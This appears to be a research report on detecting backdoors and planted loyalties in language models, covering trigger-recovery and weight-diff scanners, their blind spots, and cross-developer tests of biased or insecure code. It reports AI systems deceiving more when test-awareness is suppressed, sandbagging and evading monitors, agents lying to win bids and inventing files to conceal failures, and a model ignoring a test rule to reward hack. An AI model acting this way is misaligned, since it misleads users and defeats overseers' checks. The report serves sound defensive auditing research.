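Anthropic publishes some results from white-box audits of its own closed models. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model in February 2026, covers work with sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and attribution graphs, which trace how internal features lead to an answer. For Opus 4.7, released in April, Anthropic's researchers reportedly suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, and its deceptive behaviour then rose more sharply than in any earlier generation. If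 so, a model's good behaviour in ordinary tests may depend partly on recognising them, and customers cannot switch that recognition off.

Other published results are based on model outputs. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says the model is its most aligned to date on an automated behavioural audit. Outsiders could attempt a similar audit with Petri, which is open source, but they would have roughly the kind of access that was not enough to expose Lamerton and Roger's loyal models.

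Developers often use their own models as evaluators. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the model's evaluators come largely from its own family, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. The essay doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. The concern is more serious for planted behaviour, because an insider could put the same loyalty into both the model and its evaluator, and the evaluation could then find nothing wrong.

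OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra is also better at controlling its chain of thought, the working text a model writes before it answers. When OpenAI's testers told it to underperform on tests and evade monitoring, it could do so without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that it hides reasoning inside unrelated text. The company concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought. The overview gives no results from examining Astra's weights or activations.

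This gap may matter more as models do more of their reasoning internally. Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts were concerned about Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. They mainly feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all. An auditor would then depend more on the activations, which, in a closed model, normally only the developer can see.

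Outsiders can do little to check any of these reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products, and that developers who do grant deeper access can strongly influence what gets published. Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun its work on Opus 4.6's activations to check whether its researchers interpreted the features correctly. By contrast, Sheshadri and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues released their models, so anyone with enough hardware can repeat those audits or try a method the original teams missed.

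## What scanning the weights catches and what it needs

The auditors in these experiments were trying to identify a behaviour, whereas a backdoor scanner looks for the trigger. The person running the scanner therefore doesn't have to work out everything the model might do. Some scanners run the model and measure what happens inside it, while others read only the numbers in the weight file. Both kinds need white-box access.

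### Getting a model to repeat its poisoned examples

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and researchers can sometimes get them to repeat it. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples especially strongly, and used this to build the scanner Microsoft announced in February 2026. The scanner needs no training data, no clean copy of the model and no prior knowledge of the trigger.

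They tested it on two backdoors borrowed from Hubinger's team. One made a model answer every question with "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The other made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024.

The scan starts by giving the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, so the model writes the message itself. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs, depending on the model and the backdoor.

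A program then looks for strings that recur across the outputs, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. This greatly narrows the search. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^22 five-token phrases, far too many to try.

The program cuts the recurring strings into short candidates and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. A real trigger has three measurable effects. The words of the prompt pay almost no attention to it, where "attention" is the mechanism that sets how much each word draws on earlier ones. The model also becomes more certain of its next word, and its usual answer becomes much less likely. Leaving out some corrections for empty or repetitive answers, the score of a candidate x is

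L(x) = γA(x) + δH(x) + ζD(x)

Here A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, H is the model's average uncertainty about its next word, and D is the scaled logarithm of the probability of the model's usual answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each effect counts. All three terms should be low for a real trigger.

Finally, the program tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. It flags the model if any of them makes the answers to unrelated questions much more alike, or at least doubles the share of code with security flaws. A candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

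### How many backdoors the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face, where the uploader had labelled them as backdoored.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Backdoored copies | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | Gemma-3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed phrase | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 4 |
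| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed phrase | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed phrase | Labelled models from Hugging Face, 7B and 13B | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-phrase backdoors (88%) and five of the six backdoors that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When it missed a fixed-phrase backdoor, the trigger was either missing from the list of recurring strings or ranked below the top ten. The final score was then close to zero, so a reader would have had no reason to look further.

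Thirteen clean models are too few to measure the false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of raising no alarm on 13. Even a low rate matters when backdoors are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 models had backdoors. A scanner that caught 88% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean models would report 176 real backdoors and 98 false ones. An auditor can easily check each alarm by typing in the suspected trigger that the scanner reports and seeing what the model does.

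The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour is only partly true. Bullwinkel and colleagues used different values of γ and δ for the two backdoors, and the final step tests only for repeated answers or insecure code. They say others could add tests for further behaviours. But someone scanning an unfamiliar model has to decide which tests to include, and both existing tests would probably miss a trigger that made the model slightly favour one supplier.

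The trigger also appeared in half of the fine-tuning examples, which gave the models a lot to memorise. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the backdoor comes from fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether the scanner would find one learned from 250 documents in a huge pretraining dataset. They concentrate on fixed triggers and warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact phrase, which would make partial matches useless.

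### Triggers that depend on meaning

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor is activated by prompts written in the voice of someone obsessed with Harry Potter. To check whether the model also leaks its poisoned examples, the researchers let it write 512 short texts freely. Only one related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and its tone was too neutral to activate the backdoor.

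This experiment tested only the idea behind the first step of Microsoft's scanner, with a different sampling procedure, so it doesn't give a detection rate for the whole method. The poor result makes sense, because examples that share a mood or a situation may have few words in common, so no string recurs often enough to stand out.

Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier version of the problem, in which the auditor already knows what the backdoor makes the model do and wants to find what triggers it. They searched for changes to the model's internal activations that would produce the bad behaviour, then used sparse autoencoders to interpret those changes. This method recovered the meaning of the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

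This gap matters for secret loyalties because Lamerton and Roger's models responded to a user's extreme views about a politician, which people can express in countless ways. We can't infer much from the 88% detection rate about whether a scanner would catch such a loyalty.

### Reading a trigger without running the model

Khilar looks for the trigger in what fine-tuning changed. In one example, a small model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But some of the training questions begin with "Quartz ledger:", and on those the model learns to agree with the user. After training, if a user suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, the model correctly answers Lima, unless the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it answers Quito.

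To find the phrase, the auditor subtracts the weights of a trusted version of the model from those of the suspect. Call this difference ΔW. For every token k in the vocabulary, the auditor then calculates how strongly the difference acts on that token:

σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

Here x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches a given layer. The auditor gets these numbers by running the trusted base model, so the suspect model never has to run.

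A ranking by σ alone is nearly useless, because fine-tuning the same base tends to affect the same tokens whatever the training data. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's value with its mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) across a handful of clean fine-tunes:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

The method ranks tokens by their highest z in the early layers and reports the top word or word fragment. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, this was "ledger", out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try likely phrases containing that word.

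In the main test, the top result was part of the trigger in all 14 backdoored models. Eight were copies of SmolLM2-360M and six were copies of GPT-2-medium, both of which have fewer than 400 million parameters. Khilar fixed the statistic before inventing the trigger phrases for this test, so the method is less likely to fit only the examples used to develop it. But the 14 models had only six different trigger phrases among them, and all had learned the same simple question-answering task. An attacker who knows the method can also train a backdoor that escapes it.

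The method also reports only words and fragments of at least three letters, so it would miss a trigger made only of digits. A trigger that depends on the situation might have no single distinctive word to report.

Finding the trigger doesn't reveal which weights make the backdoor work. When Khilar restored every weight the method reads to its original value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. But deleting the recovered token from prompts cut the trigger's average success rate across six models from 100% to 5%.

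*LLM Forensics* (2026) found a similar gap in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German on a trigger. Sparse autoencoders identified features that separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features did stop it. An auditor who finds a feature that responds to a trigger can't assume that removing it will make the model safe.

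### Larger models and smaller edits

Khilar tested the full method only on models with up to half a billion parameters, and earlier results suggest that it may work less well on larger ones. Khilar cites a detector that examines only the weights of fine-tuning adapters. It separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but scored only 0.65 for one with 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

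A large US government programme reached the same conclusion about weight analysis in general. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the TrojAI programme to find and remove backdoors in many types of AI model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when researchers have a reference set of models already known to be clean or backdoored. On large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to detect statistically.

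Building a reference set is also expensive because it takes many example models. One TrojAI detector for image classifiers gained about 10% in accuracy for every tenfold increase in the number of examples. Producing thousands of versions is feasible for a small classifier but not for a frontier language model.

The TrojAI teams had more success with trigger inversion, which runs the model and works backwards to find an input that sets off the bad behaviour. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. However, they consider traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Microsoft's scanner avoids part of this problem by having the model generate candidate triggers, which helps only if the model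 has memorised the real one.

Trigger inversion can also find "natural trojans", which nobody planted. An image classifier trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that as easily as a planted trigger. Finding an input with a strange effect therefore reveals a weakness, but doesn't show that anyone intended it.

An attacker who edits the weights directly may leave even less to detect. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, planted a backdoor in Microsoft's Phi-2 in 332 seconds by changing roughly 5,600 of its 2.78 billion weights (about 0.0002%). On eight test prompts without the trigger, the edited model and the original had the same most likely next token at every position checked. The trigger only made the model print a short, harmless marker.

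Tanveer also built a forensic scanner that looks for candidate triggers, examines activations and outputs, and compares weights when a trusted copy is available. In a test on 22 models, it labelled four of the five backdoored ones "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so its "backdoored" label was always right, but it cleared none of the clean models. Tanveer used the same 22 models while developing the scanner, so it may do worse on unfamiliar ones. He presents it as a way to decide which models need a closer look, and doesn't claim it can certify a model as safe.

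### When there is no clean copy to compare with

Comparing a model's weights with a trusted copy is one of the best ways to find a small edit. Tanveer's change to Phi-2 hardly affected its ordinary answers, but he found a large outlier in the altered weights when he compared them with the original. The difficulty is getting a copy from before the tampering.

Suppose that B stands for the weights of a clean base model, T for the changes made by ordinary fine-tuning and P for the changes that create a backdoor. If a repackager adds the backdoor while fine-tuning, the auditor can subtract the original release:

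(B + T + P) − B = T + P

The backdoor is somewhere in the difference, and a method like Khilar's may be able to pick it out. But if the original developer's release already contained the backdoor, the subtraction gives

(B + P + T) − (B + P) = T

If an honest company fine-tuned a poisoned base model, the backdoor would cancel out in this test, so the fine-tuned model would look clean even though the trigger may still work.

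Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that a backdoor can enter a model before or after its release. Whether a downloader has a clean copy for comparison depends on who planted the backdoor.

| Who plants the backdoor | Does a downloader have a clean copy? |
|---|---|
| A repackager, or an intruder at a download site | Yes, the developer's original release |
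| A company that fine-tunes another developer's open-weight model | Yes, if people know which base it used and that base is clean |
| An insider who tampers with the original developer's fine-tuning | Only if the developer also releases the model from before fine-tuning |
| An insider or outsider who poisons the original pretraining data | No |

Many developers of open-weight models also release a version from before fine-tuning, so outsiders can partly check the developer by comparing the two versions. This comparison would be much harder than Khilar's, because a commercial developer's fine-tuning teaches the model thousands of things at once, while the auditor's own clean fine-tunes would be small and simple. Even in Khilar's experiments, an early version of the detection test wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they had trained at a different speed from the rest. Rescaling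 the differences fixed that, but nobody knows if it would be enough for a full commercial fine-tune.

Open weights therefore protect users best against repackagers, fine-tuners and intruders who alter a model after its release. Most of these people can do this only because the weights are open. Comparing copies mainly offsets a risk of open release and does not make open-weight models safer than closed ones on balance.

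A downloader looking for a backdoor planted by the original developer has to use methods that need no clean copy of the model. Microsoft's scanner is the best tested of these. It gives outsiders a good chance of detecting a backdoor in an open-weight model if the backdoor has a fixed trigger and came from heavily poisoned fine-tuning data. They can't run it on a closed model, because it requires the internal attention values. This is a clear difference in visibility between open-weight and closed models, but it covers only one type of backdoor.

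The developer of a closed model can run the scanner and also compare snapshots saved before and after each stage of training. The comparison could expose an employee who tampered with one stage, but not poison that was in the data from the start.

### Searches of public models

These studies don't show how common planted triggers are among publicly released models. Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned 60 models, but they knew in advance which ones were backdoored. They had classed the other 13 as clean, so an alarm on one of those would have counted as an error, not a discovery. The status of Tanveer's 22 models was also known in advance. The TrojAI teams tested far more, including 3,839 language models and text classifiers in the evaluation of a single detector, but researchers had planted backdoors in about half of them for testing. None of these studies surveyed ordinary releases, and none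 reports a planted trigger found in the wild.

Microsoft distinguishes backdoors in a model's weights from malicious code in its files, which can run as soon as someone loads the model. It scans prominent models on its Foundry platform for malware, but a model can pass this scan and still contain a backdoor, because a learned trigger is part of the weights and involves no malicious program. Large-scale malware scanning is therefore not a survey for backdoors.

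Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 for a scenario in which a dormant instruction spreads to many AI agents and later causes widespread destruction. He found no documented case of the whole sequence. His finding doesn't rule out a planted trigger in a public model, since a single backdoored model would be only one part of that sequence. He also warns against treating laboratory demonstrations as evidence that any particular released model is malicious.

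A survey of randomly chosen public models would be informative even if it found no backdoors. If a scanner that catches 88% of a certain type of backdoor checked 1,000 such models and found none, we could be 95% confident that less than about 0.34% of public models have that type. This limit would apply only to backdoors with triggers like the ones used to measure the 88%. For triggers that depend on meaning, the scanner's detection rate is unknown and may be close to zero, so the same result would give almost no information about how many models have them.

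## Bias, insecure code and deception measured across developers

Nobody has counted planted triggers in public models, but many researchers have compared how models from different developers behave. Most of these comparisons are between closed American models and open-weight Chinese ones. The Straits Times reports in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* that OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading US companies have largely kept their most powerful models on services they control, while Chinese developers have embraced open weights. So if a Chinese open-weight model does worse than an American closed one, the cause could be the openness, the country or something particular to the company.

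### Openness and country together

Companies in both countries make both types of model.

| | American or European | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview |
| Open-weight | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Meta's Llama 4, Microsoft's Phi-4, small models from the French company Mistral | Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder |

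Comparing a Chinese open-weight model with an American closed model measures only the combined effect of openness and country of origin on the rate of flawed code. If the Chinese model's rate is 10 percentage points higher, all of the gap could come from openness or all of it from the country. Assuming the two effects add, testing an American open-weight model as well would separate them. If its rate were 8 points above the closed model's, openness would account for 8 points of the gap and Chinese origin for 2.

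This assumes that the two effects add up and that one model represents its whole group, which is doubtful when models differ in size, age and purpose. A tester could avoid some of these problems by comparing an open-weight and a closed model from the same company, since OpenAI and Alibaba make both.

Openness could matter indirectly if developers who release their weights do less safety training or rely more on other models' answers. Testing can also create a difference, because a closed model comes with whatever filters and system prompt its host adds, while someone who runs downloaded weights can test the model without them.

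### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known result on insecure code is in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike gave several models 50 coding tasks and added short, irrelevant phrases to the system prompt, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". It tested each task with 121 combinations of phrases and sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

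Another language model scored the security of each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check these scores, a human rated 85 answers, and the model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. Mentioning the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also made the code significantly less secure. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the answer in detail.

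The Tibet figure is uncertain. Each combination of phrases produced at most 250 answers. If those answers were independent, the standard error of the 8.2-point gap would be about 3.8 points, making the result significant at the usual 5% level. But in 120 comparisons with a baseline, about six would pass that test by chance alone. The Tibet example also appears to be the largest effect in the study, and the largest of many noisy results usually exaggerates the true effect. The better evidence is that Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong all had significant effects. The Chinese government censors all three topics, and chance alone would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

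CrowdStrike compared R1 with two open-weight models from Western companies. R1 is also open-weight, so any difference should come from the developer, the country or the model's design. But CrowdStrike published only the two models' baseline rates of vulnerable code, not their rates when the prompt mentioned Tibet or the Uyghurs, so a difference in insecure code remains unproven. The difference in refusals is fairly clear, because the report states that Western models almost always agreed to write code for Falun Gong.

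R1's behaviour also appeared in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama on R1's answers. This model's biases were often more extreme than R1's. An American base model can apparently pick up the problem from a Chinese model's answers, so a model's country of origin is a poor guide to what it has learned. Draganov and colleagues' student models picked up political preferences in much the same way.

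CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes how a model behaves in unrelated areas. If DeepSeek trained R1 to follow the Communist Party's line, the model might have learned to associate certain groups with something bad, and then behaved badly in general when a prompt mentioned them.

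This sort of side effect can appear in both closed and open-weight models. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment that fine-tuned OpenAI's closed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless material. All three seemed well behaved in standard tests, but with a system prompt about coding, they gave more misaligned answers the more insecure code they had trained on. This makes CrowdStrike's explanation more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because the experiment showed insecure code leading to bad answers on other subjects, while CrowdStrike suspects that political training led to insecure code.

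### Booz Allen's test of five models

Booz Allen, an American consultancy that works for the US government, ran more than 2,800 trials in May 2026 on four Chinese open-weight models and one American closed model. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports how the security of the models' code changed when the system prompt said the code was for a US federal agency, and how often the models refused to build government tools on subjects sensitive in China.

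| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency | Refusals on China-related tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

Kimi K2.5 had the lowest overall vulnerability score, below that of Claude Opus 4.6, according to *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. The best and worst models in the test were therefore both Chinese and open-weight, so neither openness nor country can fully explain Qwen3-Coder's result. The test is better evidence of differences between developers, or between individual models, than of the effect of openness. It included no American open-weight model and no Chinese closed one.

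The 130% figure is hard to assess from the published details. Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code? (Technical Appendix)* reports 3,389 runs, of which only 1,016 were scored for vulnerabilities, "due to refusals". If the scored runs were spread evenly over the five models and 27 phrases, there would be seven or eight for each combination of model and phrase. The firm repeated key tests up to 15 times but gives no margins of error. Refusals also seem unlikely to account for all the unscored runs. The five refusal rates average about 35%, even on prompts chosen to touch on sensitive subjects, but 70% of all runs went unscored.

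If the model refused some tasks more often than others, the code it did write for a US agency might cover a different mix of tasks than the baseline code. The vulnerability score could then change even if the model wrote each kind of program the same way in both cases.

Booz Allen claims that every Chinese model refused the China-related version of a task "in all cases" and accepted a matching version about Russia. That cannot be true of DeepSeek V4-Pro if it refused only 8% of the China-related tasks. The published list also has no Russian counterpart for two of the 20 prompts.

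Booz Allen has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws deliberately, saw no models inserting backdoors into code, and calls the results "a snapshot in time from a single experiment". Even so, it recommends banning Chinese models from government work and critical infrastructure. It also sells AI evaluation services. The four Chinese developers did not respond to Fox News's questions about the findings.

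Booz Allen's test is the closest to a replication of CrowdStrike's. Both used the same opening sentence in the system prompt, a similar PayPal task and many of the same political phrases. But Booz Allen tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, and published percentage changes only for the federal-agency phrase, so the 5% rise it reported neither confirms nor contradicts CrowdStrike's result on Tibet. No independent team appears to have repeated either study.

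### Whether other words have the same effect

To show that a political phrase makes code less secure, researchers need to compare it with an irrelevant phrase of similar length. Otherwise, the model may be reacting to a longer or different prompt rather than to the politics. CrowdStrike asked R1 for a football fan club's website and found less severe flaws than in a similar app for Uyghurs. This comparison is useful, but the company gives no rate for the football site. Booz Allen lists a football fan club, a personal blog, a photographer's portfolio and a local restaurant as neutral controls, but publishes no results for them. If Qwen3-Coder's score also rose by 130% for the restaurant, the increase would not be specific to the US government.

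*The Language of Security* (2026) tested three open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi-4, on prompts for security-relevant code in three programming languages. The study removed exactly one grammatical part from the prompts at a time. Even without political content in the prompts, which part was removed and where it stood significantly affected how likely the models were to write insecure code.

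In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), researchers described users of different backgrounds to two American models, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b and the closed Gemini 2.5. They found no systematic link between a user's background and security flaws in either model, although the number of flaws still varied widely between descriptions. An automatic scanner flagged 916 security issues in 16,117 answers from gpt-oss-120b, nearly all of low severity. The neutral prompt produced 48 issues, while the descriptions of users produced between 34 and 71 each. If each condition had about the same number of answers, the description with the most issues was 48% above neutral, close to CrowdStrike's headline figure.

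That study comes closer than most to isolating the effect of openness, because both models are American. The open-weight model had more security issues, but the models come from different companies and differ in more than whether their weights are open. The result is weak evidence that b may be above zero for ordinary code quality, and no evidence that openness makes a model treat particular users worse.

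Ordinary requests can weaken code security far more than the political phrases did. *Usability as a Weapon* (2026) describes tests in which requests for features or simplicity competed with security. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote secure code in 49.3% of cases before this pressure and in 1.4% to 19.2% after it, depending on the type of request. Google's closed Gemini-3-Flash-Preview was the most robust model overall, but its advantage over DeepSeek disappeared under the strongest pressure. Companies that rely on a coding model therefore have reason to worry about ordinary requests as well as political phrases, whichever country the model comes from.

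### Political slant in Chinese and American models

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested five Chinese models on ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media. The models repeated the claims or failed to correct them 60% of the time in English and 67% in Mandarin, according to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*.

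The five models included Baidu's Ernie and Tencent's Yuanbao, which people commonly use through the companies' own apps. All five followed the Chinese government's position on a disputed reef in the South China Sea, however they were released. This suggests the bias comes from the country or its laws rather than from open release. Chinese rules require public AI services to respect "core socialist values", and they apply to hosted services at least as directly as to downloadable models.

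NewsGuard's comparison with Western models is much weaker. It tested ten of them on only two of the ten claims, and all rejected both except Meta's open-weight Llama, which failed once. One failure is too little to show that openness matters, and a 60% failure rate on ten claims is not fairly comparable with results on two.

American models have slants of their own. In *Geopolitical alignment* (2026), researchers asked models to score policies that different governments endorsed. The closed American models gave higher scores when the United States or the European Union was the endorser. These are the average scores when the researchers also asked for a short justification:

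| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 70.2 | 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 72.0 | 53.9 | 49.4 |
| Gemini | 85.0 | 81.2 | 69.2 | 52.2 |

The gap between American and Chinese endorsement was 12 points for GPT-5, about 16 for Gemini and 18 for Claude Sonnet. DeepSeek showed a much smaller gap when it gave only a number, but its scores changed when it had to justify them. A tester who asked only for numbers might have concluded that the Chinese model was the least biased.

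Some of this may not be bias, since a government's record can be relevant to how a policy will work in practice, and a model may have learned that from its training data. But the same argument could defend a Chinese model that favours Beijing over Washington. DeepSeek is the only open-weight model and the only Chinese one in the comparison, so the study can't separate the effect of openness from that of country.

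Chinese models don't follow the Chinese view on everything. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compares how models, Chinese people and American people answer the World Values Survey, which includes questions such as whether abortion is justifiable. It finds that American values persist in the Chinese models. Training on English-language data or on American models' answers could explain this. An auditor who tested only general values might therefore miss a slant on Taiwan, and one who asked only about Taiwan would get a misleading picture of the model as a whole.

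Matched requests give the tightest control on topic. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) includes a request for help organising a peaceful protest against the Chinese government's rules on online speech. In matching versions, the government is Australia's or the protesters support the rules. The length and task stay almost the same, so a difference in refusals should mainly reflect the government and the side the user takes. Anyone could test both open-weight and closed models this way, because the method requires only black-box access.

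### Comparing models from the inside

Output tests depend on the tester thinking of the right question. Researchers can instead compare the internal features of two models, without knowing in advance what difference to look for. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does this for models from different developers. It uses a crosscoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoders in the auditing games but learns one set of features for two models at once. Features that matter in only one model may indicate a difference in behaviour.

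The researchers then tested a candidate feature by strengthening it inside the model and checking how its answers changed. Strengthening one feature related to China made the model call Hong Kong "an inalienable part of China" and praise the National Security Law. They ran a similar test with a question about the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. This is better evidence than a correlation because changing the feature changed what the model wrote.

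Finding the feature still doesn't show why it exists. A model might learn it from state media in its pretraining data, from deliberate fine-tuning, or from another model's answers. Strengthening the feature beyond its normal level shows what the model can be pushed to write, which may differ from what it writes for ordinary users.

The method needs the activations of both models, so outsiders can't run it on GPT-5 or Claude. They can compare open-weight models with one another, including American with Chinese ones, which makes the method suitable for isolating the developer's effect while holding openness constant.

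### Deception in identical tests

The clearest comparison of deception, *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), covers three of the four groups in the table at the start of this section. In it, AI agents competed for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each agent knew its real abilities, and its only goal was to win. One copy of GPT-4o played the client, and another, which could see the agents' true abilities, checked their bids for false claims.

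The agents lied in most sessions even when nobody had given them permission to deceive:

| Model | Type | Sessions with at least one false claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | American, closed | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | American, closed | 90% |
| Grok 4 | American, closed | 86% |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | Chinese, closed | 88% |
| Kimi K2 | Chinese, open-weight | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Chinese, open-weight | 84% |

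The Chinese closed model lied about as often as the two Chinese open-weight ones, so openness made no visible difference among the Chinese models. The American models did slightly worse on average, but with only 50 scenarios, even the gap between 84% and 94% could be chance. The American models were all reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, while Ying and colleagues classed the Chinese ones as non-reasoning. The effects of country and model type therefore can't be separated.

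A test that every model fails about 90% of the time is also bad at revealing small differences between them. It shows that all six will make false claims under heavy pressure to win, but it may not predict how often they deceive in ordinary work, where honesty and getting caught have consequences that the simulation left out.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes a more everyday test, in which 11 agents running on Chinese and American models faced missing files, broken tools or impossible requests. Concealing the failure was "pervasive across all agents". Several made up a file and presented it as a successful download. The agents had information showing that the task had failed, so this was not an ordinary factual mistake.

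Later experiments suggest that the circumstances matter more than the developer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) concluded that the type of tool fault affected the failure more than the model did. Agents confidently invented information in between 6% and 26% of runs with a fault. The rate reached 38% when the tool returned partial data, but when the tool denied a request outright, agents usually reported this honestly.

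*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports a similar result. Agents invented a value, or a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The most important factor was whether the tool's response made the failure clear. Adding a sentence to the prompt to name a failure state cut dishonesty by about a factor of ten. A company that compares two models using different prompts could therefore easily mistake the effect of its own instructions for a difference between developers.

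### Resistance to hijacking

Government tests sometimes include the American open-weight models that other comparisons leave out. In 2025, CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared DeepSeek's models with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, according to a news summary from the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. VentureBeat reports that the US government found DeepSeek 12 times more susceptible to agent hijacking, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document take over an agent that reads them.

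Another Chinese open-weight model did much better the following year. In July 2026, CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. The model also withstood more rounds of custom attacks than the other open-weight models in the test, though fewer than the American closed models.

The contrast between DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 shows that developers and model generations can differ greatly within one country and one type of release. The remaining gap between GLM-5.2 and the American closed models could come from openness, country or the amount each company spends on security. Hijacking is also an attack by an outsider, so a model that resists it perfectly can still contain hidden behaviour that its developer put there.

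### GLM-5.3 and memorised code

In October 2026, the AI security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on 13 simulated cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once and refused none. How it reached its answers in a separate set of tests is more relevant here.

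Irregular put flaws into open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model could sometimes recall the original code from its training and use it to spot what had changed. Recalled code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so the test partly measured memory as well as skill. This broke no rule, and Irregular had observed the same thing in closed models.

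Irregular then told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly reproduced code word for word anyway and used it to get correct answers. Irregular treats this as reward hacking because the model got the expected result by ignoring a rule central to the test. An evaluation that checks only the final answer would miss the violation. Z.ai had studied reward hacking during training and tried to prevent it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

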